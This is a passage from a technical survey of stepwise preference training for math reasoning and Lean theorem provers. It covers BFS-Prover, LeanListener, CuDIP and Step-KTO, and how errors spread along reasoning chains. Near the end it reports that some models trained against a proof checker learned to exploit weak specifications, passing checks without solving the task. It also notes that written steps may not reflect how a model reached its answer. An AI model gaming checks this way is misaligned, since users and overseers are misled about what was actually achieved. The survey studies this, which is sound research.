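The line marked ⊢ is the goal still to be proved. The lines above it are the known facts. The tactic `rw [h]` uses the assumption to replace `a` with `2 * b`, so the goal becomes `2 * b + b = 3 * b`. The tactic `ring` applies the ordinary laws of algebra and closes this goal. No goals remain, so the proof is complete.

A tactic can also create goals. Induction turns one goal into two, the base case and the inductive step, and the proof is finished only when both are closed.

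Suppose a model writes `rw [← h]` as its first tactic instead. The arrow reverses the direction of the replacement, so Lean looks for `2 * b` in the goal in order to replace it with `a`. The goal contains no `2 * b`, and Lean returns an error. The two tactics make a preference pair:

| Part of the pair | Content |
|---|---|
| Prompt | The proof state with `h : a = 2 * b` and the goal `a + b = 3 * b` |
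| Preferred step | `rw [h]` |
| Rejected step | `rw [← h]` |

The proof state replaces the prefix. It lists the facts and goals that the rest of the proof depends on, so the model does not need to see the earlier tactics. The DPO loss applies unchanged because the preferred and rejected tactics are responses to the same prompt.

### BFS-Prover: searching for proofs

*BFS-Prover* (Xin, Xi and colleagues, 2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model at ByteDance to write one tactic at a time. Best-first search (BFS) builds proofs from these tactics.

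The search keeps a list of proof states that it has reached but not yet explored. It takes the state with the highest score, has the model write a few tactics for it, and runs each one in Lean. A tactic that Lean accepts adds a new state to the list, and one that closes the last goal completes the proof. An error ends that branch. The score of a state $s_L$, reached after $L$ tactics $a_0, \dots, a_{L-1}$, is

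$$\text{score}(s_L) = \frac{1}{L^{\alpha}} \sum_{t=0}^{L-1} \log p(a_t \mid s_t)$$

where $p(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the model's probability for the tactic. The sum falls with every added tactic, so without a correction the search would favour short proofs. The exponent $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, supplies the correction. Compare a state reached by one tactic with a probability of 0.3 and a state reached by four tactics with a probability of 0.7 each:

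| Path to the state | Score, α = 0 | Score, α = 0.5 | Score, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tactic at 0.3 | −1.20 | −1.20 | −1.20 |
| Four tactics at 0.7 | −1.43 | −0.71 | −0.36 |

The search explores the short path first when $\alpha = 0$ and continues the longer one when $\alpha = 0.5$. Unlike the tree searches over informal solutions, this search needs neither rollouts nor a model that estimates the value of a state.

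### How BFS-Prover learns from its own proofs

Training follows a scheme called expert iteration, in which the model searches for proofs and then learns from the ones it finds. The team started from human proofs in Mathlib and collected about 900,000 formal statements without proofs, many of which they had translated automatically from ordinary mathematics problems. Each round has the following steps:

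1. The search runs with beam search, which always takes the model's most probable tactics. The team removes the theorems it proves this way and does not train on their proofs, because they are too easy to teach the model much.
2. The search runs again on the remaining theorems with randomly sampled tactics. It saves each state and tactic along every successful proof, and also the tactics that caused errors.
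3. If the round has produced a lot of new data, the team fine-tunes the base model on all the successful state–tactic pairs collected so far. If it has produced little, they can apply DPO to the current model instead.

The proofs grew longer as training went on. In one earlier round they averaged 10.2 tactics, and in a later one 16.7.

Each DPO pair consists of two tactics for the same proof state. The preferred tactic is part of a completed proof, and the rejected tactic is one the model wrote that caused an error. The pairs come from the model's own search and need no judge. DPO is the only part of the training that uses the errors, since supervised fine-tuning leaves them out.

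Xin and colleagues set $\beta$ to 10, compared with 0.1 to 0.5 in most of the work on informal mathematics. With such a high value, a small change in the model brings the loss close to zero, so training does little to move the model further. If the odds of the preferred tactic over the rejected one rise by 35%, the loss for that pair drops from 0.693 to 0.049. With $\beta = 0.1$, the same shift lowers it only to 0.678.

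### What DPO added to BFS-Prover

The main test was miniF2F, whose test set has 244 competition problems written in formal language. The final model had gone through ten rounds of expert iteration, supervised fine-tuning on all the accumulated data, and one more round of DPO. The budget in this comparison is the maximum number of tactics a prover may generate for one theorem.

| Prover | Separate value model | Budget | miniF2F test |
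|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2.5-StepProver | Yes | 4.9 million | 65.9% |
| HunyuanProver | Yes | 1.9 million | 68.4% |
| BFS-Prover | No | 2.5 million | 70.8% |

Combining searches with three values of $\alpha$ raised BFS-Prover's score to 72.95%, or 178 problems. These were leading results in early 2025, but later provers have far surpassed them.

To isolate the effect of DPO, Xin and colleagues compared the final model with the same model before its last round of DPO. A pass is one complete search for a proof.

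| Training | 64 passes | 2,048 passes |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 64.58% | 70.38% |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then DPO | 64.98% | 70.83% |

DPO added 0.40 and 0.45 points, about one problem out of 244. The evidence for any effect is weak, because repeated runs of the same model at a given number of passes differed by 3 to 4 points from the lowest to the highest. The paper describes the improvement as consistent because the model with DPO stayed ahead as the number of passes grew. More searching helped much more, with each doubling of the number of passes adding a little over one point. Running 30% more passes would add about as much as DPO did.

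The comparison covers only the last round. DPO may also have helped in earlier rounds, when the team could use it instead of fine-tuning, but they do not report results for the whole process without DPO.

One reason to expect a small gain is that Lean already rejects illegal tactics during the search. A wrong step in an informal solution can invalidate everything after it, but an illegal tactic in a formal proof uses one call to the model and some time in Lean, and the search continues from another state. Teaching the model to avoid such tactics therefore saves computation but does not make the finished proofs any more correct.

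### A legal tactic can still lead nowhere

In the example theorem, the model could also begin with `rw [Nat.add_comm]`, which swaps the two terms of an addition and changes the goal from `a + b = 3 * b` to `b + a = 3 * b`. Lean accepts the tactic because the step is valid, but the proof is no closer to being finished. Applying the same tactic again restores the original goal, and a model could repeat this forever.

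Lean can check whether a tactic is legal in a given state without the noise that affects labels from GPT-4 or from a few rollouts, but it cannot check whether the tactic is useful. A completed proof gives some evidence of usefulness, since every tactic on its path helped to produce the final state, though some may have been detours. A legal tactic off the path is harder to judge because the search stops when it finds a proof, and an unexplored tactic might have led to an equally good one.

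BFS-Prover avoids this difficulty by rejecting only tactics that cause errors. Its rejected labels are therefore reliable, but the pairs never teach the model to avoid `rw [Nat.add_comm]` or any other tactic that runs without error but doesn't lead to a proof. Teaching this requires an estimate of how useful a tactic is. LeanListener bases its estimate on the number of goals that remain after the tactic, and CuDIP on how often further searches succeed.

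### LeanListener: counting the remaining goals

In *Local Look-Ahead Guidance via Verifier-in-the-Loop for Automated Theorem Proving*, Rajaee, Pratik and colleagues (2025) started from ReProver, an existing model that looks up relevant lemmas in a library before writing a tactic. They had noticed that many of ReProver's failures came from tactics that were malformed or did not apply to the current state. Their system, LeanListener, trains the model on Lean's response to each tactic, without needing complete proof attempts.

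Training goes through human-written proofs one state at a time. For each state, the model writes eight tactics, and the human tactic joins them if it is missing. Lean runs every tactic on that state. An illegal tactic earns a reward of 0. A legal one earns

$$R = 2 \ln\!\left(1 + e^{(G_{\text{before}} - G_{\text{after}})/2}\right)$$

where $G$ is the number of open goals. The formula gives every legal tactic a positive reward, with more for closing goals than for opening new ones.

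The rewards feed into group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares several outputs for the same prompt. It subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

Training makes tactics with a positive $A_i$ more likely and those with a negative $A_i$ less likely. It also limits the size of each update and penalises distance from the original ReProver. For a group of four tactics with different effects, the calculation gives these values:

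| Effect of the tactic | Reward | $A_i$ |
|---|---|---|
| Closes one goal | 1.95 | +1.23 |
| Leaves the number of goals unchanged | 1.39 | +0.44 |
| Splits one goal into two | 0.95 | −0.17 |
| Causes an error | 0 | −1.50 |

The number of goals is a crude measure of progress. In the example, `rw [h]` and `rw [Nat.add_comm]` both leave one goal open, so they get the same reward, although only the first brings the proof closer to its end. Induction can be essential to a proof, yet it gets a lower reward than a tactic that merely rearranges the goal. The reward depends only on the immediate result of each tactic, so it takes little compute but misses how the tactic helps later in the proof.

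### LeanListener against DPO

Rajaee and colleagues also trained ReProver with DPO to prefer legal tactics to illegal ones in the same state. In the offline version, the original ReProver generated a fixed set of 251,000 pairs. In the online version, they replaced the model generating the tactics with the latest one every 50 updates, and they used the same schedule for GRPO.

The team tried three ways of pairing each illegal tactic with a legal one. The first picked a legal tactic at random. The other two considered only legal tactics that the model wrongly ranked below the illegal one, and picked either the most probable or the least probable of them. The table reports offline DPO with the most probable tactic and online DPO with the least probable. The last column is the share of test theorems that each model proved.

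| Training | Legal tactics among the top eight | States with no legal tactic | Theorems proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original ReProver | 40.8% | 12.7% | 52.8% |
| Offline DPO | 37.8% | 29.1% | 33.2% |
| Online DPO | 44.8% | 11.9% | 50.9% |
| LeanListener (GRPO) | 51.0% | 7.4% | 53.2% |

Offline DPO reduced the share of proved theorems to between 31% and 36%, however the team chose the pairs. The model's tactics grew from an average of 22 tokens to more than 110. Rajaee and colleagues suspect that length and legality were correlated by chance in the pairs, so DPO trained the model to write longer tactics. Likelihood displacement could produce the same result, because a fixed set of pairs does not stop probability from moving to bad tactics outside the set. The team did not track these probabilities.

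After online DPO, the model wrote more legal tactics than before but proved slightly fewer theorems. The preferred tactic in these pairs only had to be legal, whereas BFS-Prover required it to be part of a completed proof. This may be why DPO hurt here and did no harm in BFS-Prover, but the two projects also differ in their models, their data and probably their value of $\beta$.

LeanListener's lead over ReProver is less than half a percentage point. On a harder test set, with lemmas that were supposed to be absent from training, it scored 41.1% against 40.9%. The gain in speed is clearer, with LeanListener proving the same number of theorems in up to 20% less time. LeanListener almost always proved the theorems that ReProver could prove in one step, but it missed more of those that needed several steps, as one would expect from a reward based on one-step lookahead.

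LeanListener changed both the algorithm and the reward, and the team did not report a GRPO run that rewarded legality alone. The experiment therefore does not show that counting goals made GRPO better than DPO.

### CuDIP: pairs of graded difficulty

*CuDIP* (Shi, Zuo and colleagues, 2025) uses preference pairs of single proof steps. Each pair consists of two tactics that the model wrote for the same proof state. *CuDIP* estimates how useful a tactic is by continuing the proof after it.

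In CuDIP, the model writes 32 candidate tactics for a state. After each tactic, it runs ten Monte Carlo tree searches to try to finish the proof. The tactic's score is its step value, estimated from these searches as in the work on informal solutions, except that Lean confirms every success. If 7 of 10 searches succeed after `rw [h]` and 3 of 10 after `rw [Nat.add_comm]`, the scores are 0.7 and 0.3. The two tactics form a pair if their scores differ by more than a set threshold. CuDIP can therefore train the model to avoid a legal tactic that does not lead to a proof, which BFS-Prover's pairs cannot do.

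Running ten searches for each of 32 tactics takes a lot of compute, so Shi and colleagues do it for only 2,000 states in each round. They then train a second language model to predict the scores and use its predictions for the remaining states. Most of the labels are therefore predictions of scores that are themselves estimates, even though Lean checks each proof in the original sample.

The rounds use proof states of increasing difficulty, measured by the number of tactics left in a human proof from Mathlib. The first round uses states one tactic from the end, the second uses states two tactics from the end, and so on. This order is meant to teach the model to finish proofs before it learns to start them. After each round of DPO, the improved model generates the candidates for the next.

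Four rounds improved all three models tested. Each model had one search of up to 300 seconds per theorem, far less than BFS-Prover's budget, so the two systems' scores are not comparable. ProofNet is a set of undergraduate mathematics problems.

| Model | miniF2F test, fine-tuned | miniF2F test, CuDIP | ProofNet, fine-tuned | ProofNet, CuDIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathstral-7B | 34.4% | 38.5% | 11.1% | 12.7% |
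| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.3% | 36.8% | 9.4% | 11.6% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 32.7% | 36.4% | 7.7% | 9.7% |

On miniF2F, the gains are 9 to 11 problems. That is much more than DPO added to BFS-Prover, but a model limited to one short search has more to gain from better tactics than one that can search 2,048 times.

It is harder to say which part of CuDIP produced the gains. Mathstral reached 36.0% on the miniF2F test set when Shi and colleagues used the scores to make pairs, and 35.6% when they didn't. They call the improvement from scoring significant, but on this test it is one problem. Four separate rounds of training gave 38.5%, while training once on the combined data from all four gave 36.4%. That difference of five problems could come from going from easy to hard or from generating new pairs with an improved model, since the separate rounds did both.

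### BFS-Prover's successor

*Scaling up Multi-Turn Off-Policy RL and Multi-Agent Tree Search* (Xin, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) introduced BFS-Prover-V2 seven months after the original. The new version still writes one tactic at a time and uses best-first search, but after each round of expert iteration the team updates the model by supervised fine-tuning on successful proofs. The paper describes no round of DPO.

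BFS-Prover-V2 selects among successful tactics instead of using rejected ones. It discards tactics the model already rates as very probable, because the model learns little from them. It also discards very improbable tactics, which are often needlessly complicated. When progress stalls, the current model proves all the earlier theorems again, usually with shorter proofs, and the team trains a fresh model on a strict selection of these proofs. This removes any direct effect of the original DPO training on the model's weights.

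The 7-billion-parameter version scored 82.4% on miniF2F, compared with 73.0% for the original. A 32-billion-parameter version scored 86.1%. The score rose to 95.1% when a general-purpose model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, divided each theorem into intermediate goals for the prover. Together, more data, better selection, a larger model and planning added over 20 points, while the only estimate of DPO's effect on its own is less than half a point.

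### Provers that write and repair whole proofs

Many recent provers write a complete proof before Lean checks it, and a system can then use the error messages to repair the proof. These proofs may be much longer than those from step-by-step provers. For one competition problem, BFS-Prover-V2 found a proof with a single tactic, while DeepSeek-Prover-V2, which writes whole proofs, wrote one of more than 2,000 lines. Whole-proof systems have still scored higher. By September 2025, one of them, Seed-Prover, had reached 99.6% on miniF2F, so that test is no longer useful for comparing the best provers.

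Li, Tian and Wang (2026), in *Compile to Compress*, trained models to repair proofs. The model is given the problem, its latest failed proof and Lean's messages, but not the earlier attempts, so the input stays short. Many mistakes produce the same few messages. For one prover on miniF2F, three kinds of message accounted for about half of all errors. A repair learned on one problem can therefore help with others.

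This system uses preferences to train a separate value model rather than the prover. The value model decides which failed proof to repair next, or whether to start again. If a series of repairs ends in a valid proof, each later version counts as better than the earlier ones. If a series fails, starting afresh counts as better than any version in it.

The team tested this on PutnamBench, which has 660 problems from a difficult university competition. With 256 attempts per problem, the 32-billion-parameter Goedel-Prover-V2 solved 41 problems when it wrote every proof from scratch. After training on repairs, it solved 104 when what to repair was chosen at random and 110 when the value model chose. Learning to repair accounts for nearly all of the improvement. These results are for a single model of moderate size. On the leaderboard that Li and colleagues reproduce, the large proving system Aleph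 had solved 668 problems from a slightly expanded version of the benchmark.

*Compiler-Guided Adaptive Proof Search with Cross-Model Synergy on Context-Dependent Theorem Proving* (Liu, Yu and He, 2026) also compares failed proofs in pairs, but without preference training. A general-purpose language model compares the current proof with a proposed repair, including the errors in each, and keeps the more promising one. If several repairs in a row bring no improvement, the system starts again. On theorems from seven real Lean projects, the system raised the pass rate by 12.8 points over the average of its two underlying models and used 21.9% fewer model calls. As in *Compile to Compress*, the preferences are between whole proof attempts and guide the search.

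### From benchmarks to open problems

By late 2026, AI systems were producing formal proofs of major open problems. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026) announced a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how strongly waves can focus and for how long. The result also settles the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension. That conjecture is about how little room is needed to turn a needle. Yang (2026), in *OpenAI Announces Three Major Scientific Breakthroughs* on the Chinese news site DoNews, reports that OpenAI obtained the proof on October 18 and had a Lean version the next day. The published files include both the formal proof and one in ordinary mathematical language.

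Here the model had an argument in ordinary language before the Lean version was complete, whereas BFS-Prover searches for a proof inside Lean from the start. Lean checked the argument, but the model may have found it without any search over tactics.

Lean guarantees only the exact statement it is given. In December 2026, OpenAI posted six papers with a counterexample to the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The counterexample is a space that has the topology of a four-dimensional sphere but a different smooth structure. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) reports that the Lean proof covers one such space, while the papers state that there are infinitely many.

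The same limit matters when a checker supplies the reward during training. Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, trained models to write programs and proofs that the programs meet their specifications. The share that passed the checker rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, but some models had learned to exploit specifications that were too weak, producing valid proofs without solving the intended task. Preference pairs built from the same checks would have the same flaw.

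Tan attributes the recent progress in formal proving to training with the checker as an automatic judge and to better search when the model is used. Neither requires preference pairs of single steps. There is no public evidence on whether OpenAI used such pairs for its models. The company has released its results in much more detail than its methods. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) note in *On mass-produced math* that only ten of the hundreds of results it published on October 6, 2026, came with the prompts and a summary of the model's attempts.

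## How errors spread along a chain, and whether stepwise training reduces them

A common argument for supervising individual steps is that small errors compound. If each of 20 steps has a 0.98 probability of being correct, independently of the others, the whole chain has a probability of $0.98^{20} \approx 0.67$. Raising step accuracy to 0.99 increases this to 0.82, so halving the error rate per step prevents almost half of the failures.

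Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turned the formula round to ask how long a chain can get before its chance of success falls to $s$. With a step accuracy of $p$, the length is

$$H_s \approx \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

This gives an even chance of success for a chain of about 34 steps at a per-step accuracy of 0.98, 69 steps at 0.99 and 693 steps at 0.999.

The formula assumes that step accuracy is constant, errors are independent and a single error ruins the chain. Real chains violate all three assumptions. Suppose the model makes no errors on half of the problems and has a step accuracy of 0.96 on the other half. The average is still 0.98, but 72% of 20-step chains now succeed because the errors are concentrated in fewer chains.

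Some errors also do no harm, such as a miscalculated number that the rest of the solution never uses. A model may also correct its own errors. If it corrects half of them, a 2% error rate has the same effect as a 1% rate, and the success rate rises from 67% to 82%.

An error can also make later errors more likely. This doesn't affect the outcome in the simple model, where a single error already makes the chain fail, but it matters when the chain can recover from errors.

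### Whether one error leads to another

Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task that needs no planning and no outside knowledge. The prompt contains a dictionary that gives each of 100 common words a number between −99 and 99. In each turn the user names a word, and the model adds its number to a running total. A turn counts as correct if the model adds the right number to its own previous total, even if that total was wrong.

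The team tested open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and had them answer without written reasoning. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn. But by turn 15, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs, and accuracy on individual turns kept falling as the conversation went on.

Accuracy could fall because the text grows or because it contains mistakes. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with a history that contained a chosen share of wrong totals. Even when the history had no errors, accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting level, so length alone reduces accuracy. Accuracy fell further as they added more errors. Length had almost no effect on models with over 200 billion parameters, but errors still reduced their accuracy.

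Thinking models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering, did not show the effect. The Qwen3 thinking models' accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. However, the history held only their earlier answers, without the reasoning behind them, and the models did not refer back to those answers. The result is therefore weak evidence about how a wrong step affects a chain of thought that a model is still writing.

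The hard part of the task seems to be keeping track of the total. The models were almost perfect when they only had to look up a number or only had to add two numbers. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) reports something similar for a counter that the model writes and reads back at every step. Inserted blocks of text harmed the counter far more than they harmed the work on each item.

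With thinking, models can now carry out very long chains. In 2025, GPT-5 added up 2,176 numbers in one turn with a success rate of at least 80%. Under the simple model, this implies about one uncorrected error in 10,000 steps.

### Where the first error falls

ProcessBench contains 3,400 solutions in which experts marked the earliest error, if there was one. Zheng and colleagues found that many first errors come early, within the first four steps for GSM8K and MATH and between the second and sixth for the two olympiad-level sets. This is weak evidence that early steps are more error-prone, because the flawed solutions average only five to nine steps, and evenly spread errors would often fall in the same places. Still, a typical first error has several steps after it, in which it can spread or disappear.

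Chains with errors often still reach the right answer. On OlympiadBench, one of the olympiad-level sets, 32.2% of the solutions with the right final answer contained a faulty step, and the share rose with problem difficulty for every model. Some of these faults are mild, since the annotators also counted missing justifications as errors. In *GRACE* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning over a given text, 49.5% of the chains with at least one step unfaithful to the text still reached the right answer.

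Language models have become much better at finding the first error. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) reports scores on BIG-Bench Mistake, an older test of this skill. On multistep arithmetic, GPT-4 located 44% of the errors and OpenAI's reasoning model o3 located 91%. On word sorting, GPT-4 located 35% and o3 located 64%.

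Process reward models (PRMs) did worse on ProcessBench than the best general models. Math-Shepherd's PRM, trained on labels from rollouts, averaged 31.5 across the benchmark's four sets, while one that Zheng and colleagues trained on PRM800K's human labels averaged 56.5. They suspect that rollout labels partly explain the PRMs' weak results, because a rollout can reach the right answer through faulty reasoning and so give credit to a bad step.

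### Recovery from an inserted error

To measure directly how well models recover from errors, von Recum and colleagues tested nine open reasoning models on 600 competition problems that all nine could solve. They cut each model's own chain at one of five points, had another model add a wrong step, and sampled eight continuations. Most models still reached the right answer in a majority of continuations on nearly every problem. Early errors did more harm than late ones. The two strongest models stayed above 99% accuracy even after five wrong steps interspersed with their own reasoning.

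Recovery usually began with an expression of doubt, such as "wait", and made the reasoning longer. After a wrong step, eight of the nine models wrote 9% to 32% more text than in their original chains, and the ninth wrote almost five times as much. When the team rephrased a chain in a more confident tone without changing its content, accuracy fell more consistently than after any of the inserted errors. Training that favours tidy steps could also lower accuracy if it discourages expressions of doubt, though the experiment did not test this.

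Models recover much less well from a whole line of wrong reasoning. In *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) took complete chains that a small model had written on the way to a wrong answer and inserted them into the reasoning of models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Accuracy dropped sharply, and adding "But wait, let me think again" restored it to at most about half its normal level. These problems were probably harder for the models than those von Recum and colleagues used, and an inserted chain that already argues for an answer is harder to abandon than a single bad step.

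Inserted errors may also make models look better at recovery than they are. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) inserted arithmetic errors such as 3 + 4 = 6 into the reasoning of four models. The three distilled from DeepSeek-R1 gave the right final answer in 55% to 78% of GSM8K cases even though their reasoning had ended in a wrong answer. They explicitly corrected the error in fewer than 6% of cases.

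Phan and colleagues reported this silent recovery in at most 1.9% of all solutions when no errors were inserted. Among solutions whose reasoning ended in a wrong answer, the final answer was right in 0% to 11% of cases, depending on the model and the test. This is still far below the rate for inserted errors, which agrees with Wu and colleagues' earlier finding that models detect artificial mistakes more easily than their own. Part of the gap is a selection effect, because this count excludes errors that a model catches while it is still reasoning.

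How far an error spreads depends strongly on how hard the task is for the model. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) took questions that Gemma-2-9B had answered correctly, corrupted one reasoning step, deleted everything after it and had the model continue.

| Test | Model's normal accuracy | Wrong answer after a corrupted step |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| MMLU | 74.8% | 22.3% |
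| BIG-Bench Hard | 57.9% | 40.9% |

The kind of corruption mattered much less. Changing a number led to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on GSM8K, but in 64.5% on the multistep arithmetic problems of BIG-Bench Hard. On hard questions, the model might sometimes have failed on a second attempt even without the corruption. However, Jia and Mu found that failed continuations reused more words from the corrupted step than successful ones did, which suggests that the error contributed.

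Stepwise training can therefore help most on problems near the limit of a model's ability, where the model cannot easily work around a bad step. Most experiments on stepwise preferences used models that do not produce long reasoning, and these probably correct fewer of their own errors than later models do.

### What the stepwise methods measured

The main result reported for nearly every stepwise method, from Step-DPO to CGPO, is higher final accuracy. Step-DPO, for example, raised the accuracy of the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2 on MATH from 61.7% to 64.7%. If solutions had seven steps and the simple model held, the error rate per step would have fallen from 6.7% to 6.0%. But the same gain could come from better recovery from errors, or from choosing an easier method at the start, with no change in how often a step is wrong.

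Setlur and colleagues also measured step values and found that per-step DPO raised them at every position in the solution, so the improvement is not confined to the last few lines. The steps may still contain as many errors as before, because a step's value also rises when the model gets better at finishing from the same point.

LeanListener's experiments come closer to measuring the error rate. Online DPO increased the share of legal tactics but not the number of theorems proved, so fewer bad steps do not guarantee more solved problems.

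The remaining kind of evidence comes from counting faulty steps in solutions that reach the right answer. These counts matter when people want to use the reasoning as well as the result. Uesato and colleagues counted such steps for reinforcement learning, and Step-KTO reports a count for a stepwise preference method.

### Step-KTO: labels without pairs

In *Step-KTO*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2025) trained Llama models on labels for individual steps and answers. Their method extends KTO (Kahneman-Tversky optimisation), which needs no pairs of answers because each answer is labelled good or bad. KTO is based on the finding by psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky that people judge results as gains or losses from a reference point.

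With $\rho(y)$ as the log-ratio of an answer, KTO gives the answer the value

$$v(y) = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\,\sigma\big(\beta(\rho(y) - z_0)\big) & \text{if the final answer is right} \\ \lambda_U\,\sigma\big(\beta(z_0 - \rho(y))\big) & \text{if it is wrong} \end{cases}$$

The reference point $z_0$ is the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model. A good answer gains value only if its log-ratio rises above $z_0$. The constants $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ weight good and bad answers, respectively. The loss for each answer is its constant minus its value.

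Step-KTO adds a second loss of the same form for the steps:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Step-KTO}} = \mathbb{E}_{y}\big[\lambda_y - v(y)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{s}\big[\lambda_s - v_{\text{step}}(s)\big]$$

Here $v_{\text{step}}$ uses the log-ratio of one step given its prefix and has its own reference point. A program labels the final answer, and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct labels each step by comparing it with a reference solution. With the team's setting of $\beta = 0.1$ and all weights at 1, every step starts with a loss of 0.5. If a step's log-ratio is later 1 above the reference point, the loss is 0.475 for a step labelled good and 0.525 for one labelled bad.

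In the baker's failed solution, the answer loss lowers the probability of all six lines, while the step loss counteracts this for lines 1 to 3 and lowers the probability of the faulty line 4 further. In a solution that reaches 150 dollars through two errors that cancel, the answer loss raises the probability of every line, while the step loss lowers the probability of the faulty ones. Step-DPO does not train on solutions of this second kind.

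Step-KTO also needs no correct alternative from the same prefix. The drawback, as in Full-Step-DPO, is that correct opening lines do not cancel out, so how training treats them depends on the step labels and the balance between the two losses.

In each round, the current model writes eight solutions to every training problem, and training uses at most two right and two wrong ones. The team drops problems that the model solves every time. If it never solves a problem, they add the reference solution. These are the scores on MATH-500, a 500-problem part of MATH:

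| Model | Rounds | Starting model | KTO | Step-KTO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 3 | 53.4% | 60.6% | 63.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 1 | 74.6% | 75.6% | 76.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 1 | 75.8% | 78.6% | 79.6% |

The paper's main reported gain, from 53.4% to 63.2%, is measured from the starting model, and most of it comes from KTO with answer labels alone. With step labels added, the smallest model solves 13 more problems (2.6 points), and the larger ones solve three and five more.

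Lin and colleagues also ran Step-DPO for one round on the smallest model, using Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct to find the errors. Step-DPO scored 56.8%, compared with 59.4% for one round of Step-KTO and 58.2% for a whole-answer version of DPO with an added imitation term. Step-DPO therefore had no advantage over the whole-answer method in this test.

### Faulty steps in correct solutions

To count faulty steps, Lin and colleagues used another model, QwQ-32B-Preview, to look for the first error in every MATH-500 solution with the right final answer. They did this only for the 8-billion-parameter model. They published percentages, which together with the accuracy scores give the number of solutions.

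| Round | KTO: right answers | With a faulty step | Step-KTO: right answers | With a faulty step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 267 | 73 (27.3%) | 267 | 73 (27.3%) |
| 1 | 281 | 69 (24.6%) | 297 | 68 (22.9%) |
| 2 | 297 | 67 (22.6%) | 318 | 66 (20.8%) |
| 3 | 303 | 64 (21.1%) | 316 | 63 (19.9%) |

Step-KTO lowered the share of flawed solutions from 27.3% to 19.9%, but KTO reached 21.1% without step labels. In every round, the two methods differed by one flawed solution. Step-KTO's percentages are lower almost entirely because it solved more problems. It ended with 253 right answers in which the judge found no error, 14 more than KTO.

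A difference of 1.2 percentage points is far too small to show that step labels reduce faulty reasoning. With about 300 solutions on each side, its standard error is roughly 3 points. The drop from the starting model is more convincing, at about two standard errors, but most of that drop also occurs with answer labels. Similarly, Uesato and colleagues' outcome reward model lowered trace error about as much as their PRM did.

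The judge, QwQ-32B-Preview, is another source of doubt. It scored 78.7 on the MATH part of ProcessBench, so it makes a fair number of mistakes, both missing errors and flagging correct steps. According to *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026), earlier work found that such judges tend to confirm the final answer instead of checking the steps. A judge that does this would miss errors in solutions that all have the right answer. Having people or a stronger model recount the errors would be more useful here than another accuracy score.

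### A correct step is not always a faithful one

Lin and colleagues say they aim for "faithful" reasoning steps, but they counted errors. A step is correct if it follows from the problem and the earlier steps, and faithful if it reflects how the model actually reached its answer. Jia and Mu's experiment shows how a step could be correct without being faithful. On GSM8K, Gemma almost always reached the right answer after a corrupted step, so that written step had little influence on the result, and the original, correct step may have had just as little.

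Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, tested whether a reader can tell from the text which steps influence the answer. They used 50 rollouts to measure each step's advantage, which is how much the step changes the probability of reaching the model's own final answer, right or wrong. In one geometry solution, the model wrote that it might have made an error in the problem setup, which had no effect. Later it wrote, in almost the same words, that the error might be in the coordinates of a point, and that step raised the probability from about 52% to 94%.

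Language models that read the solutions identified important steps better than guessing based on how common such steps are, but fell well short of the accuracy that measurement noise would allow. A judge fine-tuned for this task identified the important steps fairly well in solutions with wrong answers, but still missed most of them in solutions with right answers.

Du and colleagues also found that in 61% of Qwen3-1.7B's responses with thinking, the chance of success stayed above 50% from the first step to the last. They conclude that the model had effectively solved these problems before it began to write. That goes too far, because the rollouts contain more reasoning. A model may need to reason to solve a problem even if it doesn't depend on any particular step.

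This limits oversight because a judge who approves every step has checked only the written argument, not the process that produced the answer. Step-DPO and Step-KTO train on such approval, so they could make the written argument cleaner while the model still reaches its answers in some other way. Per-step DPO uses labels from rollouts, which measure whether a step affects the outcome. These labels don't establish faithfulness either, because a step can affect the outcome without accurately describing the model's reasons.

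## What stepwise pairs cost to make

The model in training can usually write both steps of a pair, so the cost depends mainly on where the label comes from.

| Source of the label | What it consumes | What else it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | Time to read every step up to the first error | Mathematical training |
| Stronger model as judge | One careful reading of each wrong solution | Access to such a model |
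| Rollouts | Several continuations from every step | A known final answer |
| Tree search | A few search iterations per step | A known final answer |
| Inserted errors | A script, or some extra samples | Correct solutions |
| Proof checker | One run of Lean per tactic | A formal statement |

If each of the 800,000 human labels in PRM800K took 30 seconds, labelling would take about 6,700 hours, more than three years for one full-time annotator. Stepwise pairs need fewer judgements. A person who reads four steps to find each error would make about 43,000 judgements to locate 10,795 errors, one for each pair in the Step-DPO dataset. Even so, the expense of human labels was one reason Lu, Zhou and colleagues turned to inserted errors.

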